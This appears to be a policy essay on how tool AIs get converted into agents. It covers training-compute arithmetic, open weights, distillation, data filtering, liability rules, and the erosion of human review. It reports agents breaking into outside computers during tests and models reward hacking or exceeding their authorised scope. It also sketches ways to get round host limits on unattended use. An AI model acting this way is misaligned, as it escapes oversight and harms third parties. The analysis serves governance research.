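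Whether this counts as a new ability depends largely on the definition. The training added no new kind of step, but the model can now do a task that it almost never completed before. Critics of tool AI are probably right that a good predictor contains most of the parts of an agent. But getting it to use them dependably over hundreds of steps can still take substantial training, and giving it more attempts at the same question is a poor substitute for that training.

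### The arithmetic of fine-tuning

A standard rule, which *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also uses, estimates the computation needed for training:

```
training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
```

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes

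```
6 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^19 FLOP
```

This is a generous amount of data, about 30 times as many tokens as in the 78 transcripts. A pre-training run of 10^25 FLOP still takes about 170,000 times as much computation as the fine-tuning. On processors that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the fine-tuning would take about 42 processor-hours and the pre-training nearly 800 processor-years.

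Annotating the examples for further training often costs more than the computation. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) puts the cost of computation at $0.00002 to $0.0003 per training example for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Even cheap machine-made annotation costs about $0.001 per example, and transcripts that doctoral students produce by hand cost far more.

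The rule also understates the resources that reinforcement learning needs, because the model has to generate every attempt before it can learn from it, and the processors may sit idle while a search or a test runs. Someone also has to build the tasks and write checks that the model can't exploit. In one of DeepSeek's experiments, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, because the model had learned to score well without solving the problems.

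### Matching the frontier

The developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two very large open-weight models, trained them specifically for agent work, in line with the growing role of post-training that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. If a strong predictor could become a leading agent with almost no further training, developers would have little reason to do more than a small amount of it.

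Leading developers publish little about how they divide computation between stages of training, so the share that goes to reinforcement learning is uncertain. DeepSeek's figures for R1 put it at about 5 per cent, including the preparation of data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses very small models to look for the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total increased. When the total was small, extra pre-training was more useful because the model was too weak to benefit much from practice. Leading models are thousands of times larger, so the rise is a better guide to them than the exact percentages.

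These shares still show how far a minimal conversion might be from a frontier agent. The table applies them to a developer who has spent 10^25 FLOP on pre-training.

| Training | FLOP | Multiple of the fine-tuning estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 6 × 10^19 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning at 5% of the total | 5 × 10^23 | About 9,000 |
| Reinforcement learning at 32% of the total | 5 × 10^24 | About 80,000 |
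| Pre-training | 10^25 | About 170,000 |

A small company that obtained the weights of a strong predictor could afford to fine-tune it and would probably get an agent that handles short or familiar tasks. Matching a leading developer's agent by the same methods might take thousands of times more computation, along with a large collection of realistic tasks. No study described here measured those requirements directly by taking a frontier-scale predictor with no agent training and training it until it equalled the best agents.

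Distillation can replace some of the reinforcement learning. A model trained on transcripts from a leading agent gains some of the abilities that the agent's developer paid for, as happened with GPT-5's transcripts in the experiment with 78 examples. The evidence from mathematics suggests that a model can also learn skills this way that reinforcement learning would not have given it. But somebody must already have built the agent that produces the transcripts. If every leading developer built only tools, the first group to build an agent would have no such transcripts and would have to pay for much of the reinforcement learning itself.

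## Who can convert a model, and which restrictions reach them

Anyone who can query a model can put a scaffold around it, but retraining it normally requires the weights. Who can convert a tool into an agent therefore depends largely on how its developer distributes it. The table shows what remains of each kind of restriction for five actors when the developer has deliberately built the model as a tool.

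| Actor | Routes of conversion | Limits on action | Limits on training | Limits on access | Limits on scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | All | Self-imposed or legal | Self-imposed or legal | None | Self-imposed or legal |
| Paying user of a hosted model | Prompt and scaffold; fine-tuning if the host sells it | Cover only the host's own software | Hold | Hold while the host enforces them | Hold |
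| Downloader of open weights | All, within budget | Gone | Cover past training only | Gone | Cover past training and perhaps the user's hardware |
| Thief | All, within budget | Gone | Cover past training only | Gone once security fails | As for a downloader |
| Rival that copies outputs | Trains a model of its own | Gone | Do not cover the rival's model | Hold in part | Cover the rival's own training |

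The developer has the most freedom to convert a model. It holds the weights, training data and computing power, so it can restore anything it left out. Rules for customers don't apply to its own staff, and only the law or the company's own resolve can stop it.

### Looping a hosted model

A host that only answers questions controls its own servers but not its customers' computers, so customers can run the loop there. For example, a bookkeeper's program might ask every morning which unpaid invoice to chase and how to word the reminder, then send it and include any replies in the next day's question. The host executes nothing and only answers a series of ordinary questions about invoices.

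The host can still make such a loop slower or less capable. A limit of 50 questions a day would stretch a thousand-step task to 20 days, and most people who ask their own questions would never notice the limit. The customer could partly get around it by asking for a whole script instead of one command at a time, but the loop would then have fewer chances to correct a mistake.

Limits on memory have a similar effect. A host can delete everything between requests and restrict the length of each question. The customer's program can still keep its own notes, although GPT-6 Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 with notes than with its hidden reasoning preserved. A strict length limit would shorten the record that a loop depends on, but it would also stop a lawyer from asking about a long contract.

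The host can also restrict the form of the answers. LawZero's predictor returns a probability, which no program can run as a command. A customer could work around this by using a small open-weight model to generate ten possible actions for the predictor to rate. The resulting agent could choose only from those actions, so the restriction may make it considerably less capable.

Finally, the host can forbid unattended use and look for signs of it, such as questions that arrive every few seconds through the night. Other signs, such as command output in the questions, are ambiguous because programmers also paste it in by hand. A host that finds a forbidden loop can close the account, and it can withdraw a model that proves more dangerous than expected.

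### Once the weights are public

All these measures depend on requests passing through the host's servers. A person who has downloaded the weights sends no requests to the developer, can remove any limit on speed or memory, and can keep the copy even if the developer later withdraws the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that developers permanently lose the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model once they release the weights. Anyone with the weights can also often easily reverse safeguards trained into the model, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests.

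Restrictions on a model's past training keep some of their value after its release. If a developer releases a predictor that hasn't been trained for agent work, anyone who downloads it to build an agent has to do that training themselves, which takes few resources only if the agent is modest.

Most leading open-weight models offer no such protection. Their developers have already trained them as agents, so someone who wants an agent today can download one. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, presents GLM-5.2 as "Built for Long-Horizon Tasks", according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks for which people pay to use closed models.

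A thief can do everything a downloader can, but with a model that the developer never meant to release, which might be the most capable in the world. If that model is a tool, the thief still has to convert it into an agent, probably without the developer's scaffolds, practice tasks or computing power. Keeping the most capable models as tools would therefore reduce the damage from a theft, though less so if a government backs the thief.

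### How long closed weights keep a lead

Keeping weights private also does little good once someone else publishes an equally capable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares models using an index that combines many benchmarks. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The difference was 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

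AISI measured the delay for cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks that test particular skills, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also used simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

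One would expect the longer delay on long tasks if agent skills were harder to reproduce than knowledge. AISI treats this delay as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Also, a model that stops halfway may lack either the skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan, and AISI's results cannot distinguish the two.

Later figures are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch's cyber index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score.

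| Measurement | Date | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Raschka, best US open model (Amazon Ergo) | December 2026 | General | 6 months |

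The true delay may be longer. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Even an eight-month delay would be short compared with the time it takes to pass a law.

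These figures measure how soon other developers build a comparable model, not how soon someone could convert a tool into an agent. They also come from a period when leading companies sold access to agents and open-weight developers could learn from those agents' outputs. The delay might be longer if the leading companies sold only tools.

Price is unlikely to delay anyone for long. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens in one of its simulated networks costs about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards were a year or less behind the best models.

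### Copying an agent from its outputs

A rival without the weights can still train its own model by distillation, as in the small-scale experiment with 78 transcripts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

According to The Hacker News (2026), Moonshot conducted over 3.4 million exchanges, which targeted agentic reasoning, tool use, coding and programs that operate a computer. DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges targeted reasoning and grading answers against marking schemes, which could supply rewards for reinforcement learning. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, mostly for agentic coding and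 coordinating software tools. If these figures are right, about 99 per cent of the exchanges came from two companies that mainly sought agentic skills.

The accusations come from a competitor, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, but objects here to the false accounts and the breach of its terms. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the rivals' models improved. A distilled model learns best what its trainers thought to ask about, and there is some evidence that this leaves gaps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models at cyberattacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason.

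The case also shows how hard it is for a host to enforce limits on use. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages fewer than 700 per account, which many honest customers would exceed. Anthropic had to link the accounts through their network addresses and other technical traces. Rate limits on each account would have achieved little, because the operators could open more accounts.

If the copied model is a tool, a rival could produce transcripts of an agent by running the tool in a loop on its own computers and keeping the attempts that succeeded. If the tool performed poorly in the loop, this would yield few good examples of long tasks. A host could make copying harder by showing only final answers, since imitation works best with the reasoning included, but users would also lose the explanations they need to check the tool's advice.

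### Filtering the training data

Restrictions would still hold after a model's weights were released if the model itself were hard to convert. The most relevant experiment concerns dangerous knowledge rather than agency. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether leaving a subject out of a model's training data makes it hard to teach the model that subject later. They used a list of keywords to find documents that might relate to biological weapons, and a trained classifier to decide which ones to remove. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data.

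The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject but performed as well as the unfiltered models in other areas. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, added after pre-training, had mostly failed within a few dozen steps.

This is a large improvement, but the attack was small, taking about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly nine hours on one of the processors assumed in the earlier estimate for fine-tuning. The result doesn't show that filtering would stop an attacker with more data and a few hundred processors. Filtered models could also use the missing information when it was supplied to them, for instance by a search tool.

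Agency would be much harder to filter out than a subject. Documents on a technical subject share a vocabulary and make up a small part of all text, but nearly all writing describes people pursuing goals. A recipe, a court judgment, a bug report and the history of a war all describe someone who wants something and takes steps to get it. A classifier that removed every such document would leave little besides tables and definitions.

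A model trained on what was left would also be a poor tool. It could not predict how a competitor would respond to a price cut, because that depends on what the competitor wants. It also could not judge whether an answer was dangerous, because that requires some idea of what a malicious person would do with it. LawZero keeps such text and rewrites it as evidence about people, partly because its predictor has to model them.

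Developers could filter more narrowly and remove only transcripts of AI agents, logs of commands and examples of tool use. This would probably make a model clumsier when first run in a loop, but it would be fairly easy to undo. Restoring a technical subject requires teaching the model many separate facts, whereas an agent's habits are general, and a few thousand transcripts may be enough to teach them to a model that already understands software and people. The weakness that O'Brien's group found matters even more here, because a scaffold can put instructions and worked examples into every prompt.

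A useful experiment would be to train two large models, one with all agent transcripts filtered out of its training data, and measure how much fine-tuning that model needs to match the other on long tasks. Filtering would be pointless as a barrier to conversion if a little fine-tuning were enough. But if catching up took a substantial fraction of the original training, developers would have a safeguard that remained after release.

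Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with limited ability to plan, or question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do. A model that can't plan would be harder to convert, but it would also be useless to someone who wants advice on a long project. Avoiding certain questions is a trained refusal, so it protects a hosted model much better than a published one.

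### Liability for a converted tool

Where technical restrictions fail, the law can still make conversion expensive. Aguirre wants strict liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent, so the companies responsible would have to pay for any harm even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Liability would also be joint and several, so all the responsible parties would be liable to the victim and would have to settle the shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

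Developers could qualify for the ordinary rule, under which a victim has to prove fault, by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or provably safe, or that it used less than a tenth of the computation allowed by the proposed caps. Every exemption would require an approved safety case except the one based on computation, which would require only credible estimates.

The exemption relevant to tool AI is the one for passive systems, which Aguirre defines to account for conversion. A system is passive only if it has very little ability to act or complete complex tasks without people, "even under modest modification". His proposed safety standards similarly treat a system as strongly autonomous if it "can easily be made to perform" tasks with many steps. A developer therefore could not qualify for the exemption just by selling a model without an agent loop.

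The protection this gives depends on how "modest" is defined, which Aguirre leaves to industry groups, non-profits and government agencies. Adding a scaffold surely counts, and so should an inexpensive fine-tune. Reinforcement learning that takes 5 per cent of a model's total training computation is harder to classify, because that is a small share but may cost a very large sum. A broad definition would leave hardly any capable general planner classed as passive, while a narrow one would exempt systems that a customer could convert in an afternoon.

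Aguirre gives GPT-4 as an example of a system that is not strongly autonomous, although people had put it into AutoGPT in 2023. This makes sense if the test is whether the converted system performs well, since AutoGPT often stalled. But scaffolds improve, so a model that is passive at release could stop being passive a year later without any change to its weights. The regulator could review the exemption every few months if the model is hosted, but a developer that has released the weights would have no way to withdraw them.

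The timing of conversion is also a problem for Aguirre's licensing rules. A model that is general and intelligent but not autonomous would need registration before training and an approved safety case before deployment. A model strong in all three would need its safety plan approved before training. A customer who adds a loop moves the model into the stricter category long after that approval was due, so regulators would have to classify it from the start by what others could turn it into.

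Suppose a small logistics firm connects a hosted model to a hospital's booking system and lets it run unattended. The model deletes thousands of appointments, and patients suffer £50 million of harm. If the model counted as passive, its developer would face only the ordinary liability rule, and could point out that it had sold answers to questions and forbidden unattended use. The firm would be the obvious defendant because it built and ran the autonomous system, but it has only £1 million, so the patients could recover very little of their loss.

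If the model did not count as passive, the patients could probably claim the full amount from the developer, which would then have to recover the firm's share from the firm. Aguirre's proposal covers creating and operating a dangerous system but doesn't cover the case where a customer adds the last component, so a court or legislature would have to decide whether the developer had helped create the system. Holding the developer liable seems the better rule for hosted models, because the developer can watch for loops, limit them and charge for the risk, and is far more likely to be able to pay.

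The same rule would strongly deter developers from publishing open weights, because they cannot supervise people who have downloaded a model but would have to pay for whatever those people built. Aguirre would probably accept this, since he wants no exemption from safety criteria for open-weight models and wants regulators to assume that people will remove any safeguard they can. Current US practice is closer to the opposite. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that the White House's voluntary cyber-risk reviews cover certain closed models but reportedly no open ones so far.

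Liability works only on people whom a court can find and who have something to lose. It gives a large developer reason to guard its weights and watch its customers, but it would hardly deter a thief, an anonymous downloader or a company in a country that ignored the court's judgment. Courts also award damages only after the harm, which is no use if the harm is catastrophic. Aguirre would therefore let judges order dangerous projects to stop, and he regards liability as a quick first measure until governments can regulate the largest risks directly.

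## Whether developers and users would leave a tool as it is

A tool AI would remain a tool only as long as its developer and customers wanted it to, even if nobody could steal or copy it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that competition would push them towards agents, for two reasons. An agent is worth more to its owner, who doesn't have to wait for a person to approve and carry out each answer. It can also become more intelligent, because it can choose what to compute, read and test.

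### The person as a bottleneck

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a whole process gains when part of it gets faster. Suppose people's work takes up a share h of the original time, and an AI does everything else s times as fast as before. Then

```
speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)
```

If a ten-hour job includes an hour of human review, h is 0.1. However fast the AI becomes, the job still takes at least an hour, so the speed-up cannot exceed tenfold.

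| Speed of the AI's part | Hours for the whole job | Speed-up | Review's share of the time | Further speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 10 | 1 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 2 times | 5.5 | 1.8 | 18% | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 1.9 | 5.3 | 53% | 2.1 |
| 100 times | 1.09 | 9.2 | 92% | 12 |

The incentive to drop the reviewer (last column) is small while the AI is slow and large once it is fast. Hiring more reviewers would let a company handle more jobs at once, but each job would still take at least an hour and cost an hour's wages.

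Gwern's extreme example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. If a person accounted for half the delay in each decision, automating the rest could at most double the speed, and rivals without such a person would get to the profitable trades first. Trading firms accept the danger of full automation. In 2012, faulty software cost Knight Capital about $440 million in under an hour.

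Most work is less urgent, and there the decision depends more on what mistakes cost. Review pays for itself when

```
chance of a serious mistake × share that review catches × loss per mistake > cost of review
```

Suppose each job gets an hour of review, which costs £50 and catches 80 per cent of mistakes, and each mistake would cost £10,000. Review is then worth keeping if the AI makes more than about one such mistake in 160 jobs. If each mistake would cost £1 million, the threshold falls to one in 16,000. But a company counts only the losses it bears itself, so where the harm falls on outsiders, its decision depends on whether it is liable.

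Developers face similar incentives with their own products. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a user would watch next. According to Gwern, it then adopted a reinforcement-learning method that chose videos for their effect on what users did later, and the lead researcher called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Users still saw a list of suggestions.

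Gwern doubts that Google Maps, Karnofsky's main example of a tool, still counts as one. Google probably tests variants on its users and keeps those that increase use, so the product as a whole has a goal even if the route calculation has none. LawZero's consequence invariance would forbid both methods.

### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's argument about intelligence starts from the fact that some data are far more informative than others. Suppose a laboratory knows that a plastic softens somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and wants to find the temperature to within one degree. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures needs roughly 1,000 results, while one that chooses each temperature can start in the middle and halve the remaining range with each test, so it needs only 10. In general, the number of tests falls from about 1/ε to about log₂(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable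 error as a fraction of the range.

Gwern finds similar gains at every level of a system. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to compute. During training, it can pick the most useful examples, and a search program can choose the network's design. The clearest case is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves and reached professional strength. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which led it to positions that had never come up in human games.

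These examples use "action" in a very broad sense. Attention, the mechanism by which a network gives some words more weight than others, is part of nearly every modern language model, including ones that only answer questions. It has no effect outside the model, so it is no reason to let a system send emails or move money. AlphaGo's self-play also took place inside a computer, and the finished program can still just display a move.

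The argument is stronger where learning requires interacting with the world. Even there, a tool could suggest the next temperature to test and a technician could set it. If each test took an hour and the technician needed a minute, the laboratory would lose little time. But if the test were a simulation that took a millisecond, nearly all the time would go to the technician's step, and the laboratory would soon automate it. Much of the argument about intelligence therefore depends on the economic one.

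### An agent that can decline to act

Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, in which case it behaves as a tool. The set of possible agents therefore includes every tool, and the best member of a set is at least as good as the best member of any part of it:

```
max V(x) over all agents x  ≥  max V(x) over all tools x
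```

V is performance on whatever task the owner cares about. Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it operates long enough for the benefits of acting to make up for the performance lost while trying things out.

The inequality holds for the best possible systems, but a buyer gets whichever system training produced. Extra options can make that system worse. GPT-5.5, for example, did worse on Rodionov's test maze after practising on other mazes, although it could in principle have ignored the practice.

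The proof also leaves out risk and liability. Even if expected harm were subtracted from V, the best agent would do at least as well as the tool, since it could decline every dangerous action. But its owner would have to know that it would decline. Suppose a hospital is choosing between a program that drafts prescriptions and one that can also send them to the pharmacy. Even if the second program would never send one without permission, the hospital has to convince its insurer of that. With the first, it only has to show that the program has no connection to the pharmacy. A buyer can therefore reasonably pay more for a system that is unable to act than for one that is able to but doesn't.

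### Two replies

In his May 2023 post *GPT as an intelligence forklift*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a different account of where a model's intelligence comes from. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, so it makes sense to treat strength as a property of the whole system. Barak sees a pre-trained language model as a forklift for intelligence that either a person or an AI agent can use. He estimated that the pre-trained model accounts for 99.9 per cent of the total computation, and that a thin layer of further training and prompts turns it into a chatbot or a share-trading agent. He argued that nobody could carry out trillions of training steps if the model had to act and wait for a reward each time.

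In a comment posted as boazbarak, he applied this to Gwern's essay and called the choice between tools and agents more a matter of specialisation than of competition. In another comment, he pointed out that even agents like AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, can lose to simple strategies designed to exploit them, which weakens Gwern's case for learning by action.

Barak's figure looks out of date. DeepSeek used about 5 per cent as many processor-hours to turn V3 into R1 as it had to train V3. Prediction may still account for most of the computation, so he could be right that most of the intelligence comes from it.

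His reply doesn't address the economic argument, and he did not intend it to. He expressly declined to claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits, or that a person must always stay in the loop. If anything, his picture makes conversion more tempting, because once somebody has paid for the forklift, an agent costs only a little more, and many owners can each decide to build one. A commenter on the post replied that there was competitive pressure to do so.

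Aguirre disputes how much people would lose by leaving tools as they are. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he claims that tools can provide almost everything people want from AI. Physics and medicine already have researchers, and powerful tools could speed up their work without replacing them. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and considers this a real loss. But he thinks waiting is the better choice, because people could still build more autonomous systems later, once they knew how to do so safely, but could not undo a catastrophe.

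This claim is about what humanity would lose by sticking to tools, but a company deciding whether to sell an agent considers what it would lose to its competitors. It could lose most of its customers by holding back, even if everyone would be better off if no company sold agents. Aguirre accepts that such pressures exist, which is why he wants laws.

### What companies have adopted

OpenAI connected ChatGPT to outside services and let it run code in 2023, within a year of its launch. The leading developers have all gone beyond question-answering and now sell agents.

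Their customers have moved more slowly. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. Chatbots were still the most widely scaled kind of AI, at 47 per cent, while only about two in ten organisations were scaling agents across the whole business.

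Only 37 per cent of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before, although 80 per cent said AI had made them personally more productive. One in five said running costs had limited their use of it. Large companies are therefore adopting agents faster than they can show profits from them, which suggests that they are acting on expected gains or fear of falling behind. Those motives may be enough to drive the conversion of tools into agents, but they could fade if the profits never come.

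Six per cent of respondents credited AI with at least 5 per cent of operating profit and called its value significant. They were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most parts of the business. They were also more likely to have defined when a person must check a model's output. This evidence is weak, because there were only 92 such respondents and there is no way to tell whether these practices caused the profits. But it suggests that companies can profit from agents while keeping people involved in some of the work.

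### Speed with and without review

Agents appear to be much faster and cheaper than people at office work, but checking their results would reduce the advantage. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same office tasks. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3 per cent less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. Across all the tasks, people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two agents whose costs the study estimated averaged $0.94 and $2.39. If a person spent a tenth of the time they would need to do each task on checking the agent's result, the speed-up would fall from 8.5 to about 4.6. The speed comparison also excludes the tasks that the agents failed, which someone would have to notice and redo.

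OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) includes both costs. It models an expert who reviews the AI's draft of a professional task and does the work again if the draft isn't good enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) sets out the numbers for GPT-5. The expert would need 404 minutes to do the task alone and 109 minutes to review a draft, which the model writes in 4.5 minutes. The expert rejects 61 per cent of drafts, so the speed-up is

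```
404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) ≈ 1.12
```

Without the review or the repairs, the speed-up would be 404 / 4.5, or about 90. The formula assumes that the expert starts from scratch after every rejection, which accounts for about 246 of the 360 minutes a task takes on average. If repairs took no time, the speed-up would be 3.56, or 3.7 if the model also wrote its drafts instantly. The true figure for this workflow lies between 1.12 and 3.56. *GDPval* leaves out the time normally spent reviewing a human professional's work, which understates the AI's advantage, but it also assumes that reviewers never miss a fault.

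At GPT-5's level of quality, a company would be foolish to skip the review, because most of the drafts would be unsatisfactory. The incentive to skip it grows as models improve. If experts accepted nine drafts in ten and redid the rest, the speed-up would be about 2.6, and review would take up 71 per cent of the remaining time, so the company would be paying mainly for checks that found nothing wrong.

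### How review wears away

Companies may reduce human review without deciding to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

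The company reached its target after ten months. By then, about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
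| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. Managers had asked for more output without asking for less scrutiny, but reviewers couldn't keep up. Amdahl's law would predict this when a company's output grows faster than its capacity to review.

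Quality did not obviously suffer, since the share of changes that developers reversed did not rise and there was no sign of more follow-up repairs. These measures would miss a security hole that nobody had found yet, or code that becomes hard to maintain. The company also didn't assign AI tools at random, and He and colleagues' preferred estimate of the gain in each developer's output is 1.46 times, well below the raw doubling. The lack of visible harm matters as much as the speed in whether a tool is turned into an agent, because it gives managers little reason to bring the reviewers back.

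Open-source projects provide weaker evidence of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related software from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and this rate held steady. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the study weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

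A reviewer who remains may also become less effective. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) draws on decades of automation research to argue that the way companies now have people supervise agents makes those people worse at supervising. It also warns of a feedback loop. If tired reviewers approve bad work and developers train the next model on those approvals, the model may learn to produce work that tired reviewers approve.

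### Where people have stayed in the loop

Companies still have a good reason to keep people involved where people improve the result. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), a test of office work involving many linked files, 20 experts who could use agents as assistants clearly outperformed agents working alone at every level of difficulty. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three systems for which researchers reported the same advantage. These comparisons measure only quality, so they don't show whether the improvement was worth the experts' time.

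The advantage may also be temporary. Gwern describes how it disappeared in "advanced chess", where players may consult a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, including slips of the mouse. People now mostly prepare openings.

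Ordinary tournament chess bans computer help during play, even though programs have long been stronger than any human. The ban has lasted because players and spectators want a contest between people. Few businesses have customers who care that much about whether a person did the work.

Aviation is a better guide. American and European rules require at least two pilots on large passenger aircraft, although the autopilot does much of the flying. Gwern doubts that pilots still make flying safer, because human error causes most accidents. But accident figures leave out the flights that pilots saved, so they can't show whether he is right. The rule has lasted partly because a crash is so costly and frightening, and partly because removing the pilots would save an airline wages but wouldn't make its flights any faster. A person approving share trades, by contrast, slows the trading down.

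Gwern reports that the US Air Force struggled to recruit enough people to oversee its drones, and that the pressure of operations was leading overseers to approve decisions without properly checking them. By 2019, Pentagon documents had begun to discuss autonomous weapons whose actions people would audit only afterwards, despite earlier promises to keep a person in control.

The law can also require human involvement directly. European data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to avoid purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. A rule like this can keep a bank employee in the process, but making that employee think about each case is much harder. The silent approvals at He and colleagues' software company would probably satisfy the wording of many such rules.

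Developers have sometimes restrained themselves without a law requiring it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had broken into outside organisations' computers during tests, and both companies paused some of their training or testing. OpenAI also reportedly shelved a planned release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. These pauses were costly, so they are evidence against the view that competition makes any restraint impossible. But they came only after something had visibly gone wrong, and some lasted just a few weeks. Both companies used the time to strengthen controls on agents, and neither went back to selling only systems that answer questions. A developer that did go back would give up the market for agents to its rivals, unless an agreement or a law made them do the same.

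## What compute caps can and cannot prevent

If companies won't hold back on their own, governments could limit the size of the models that anyone trains or runs. Aguirre proposes two technical safeguards against turning tools into agents, a cap on computation and mathematical proof that a system stays within set bounds. He starts with computation because it is easier to control than software, which costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily. Large-scale computation needs expensive chips from a handful of manufacturers, and regulators can count it.

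### The proposed limits

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes that developers report any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train or runs at more than 10^18 FLOP/s. The caps would start at 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP/s in operation. Running a model at 10^18 FLOP/s takes about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s corresponds to about 100,000.

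Aguirre adds the compute used for fine-tuning to the original model's total. A distilled model's total includes the compute used to train the larger model that supplied its examples. A developer therefore couldn't get around the cap by splitting a large training run into stages or by distilling a large model into a smaller one.

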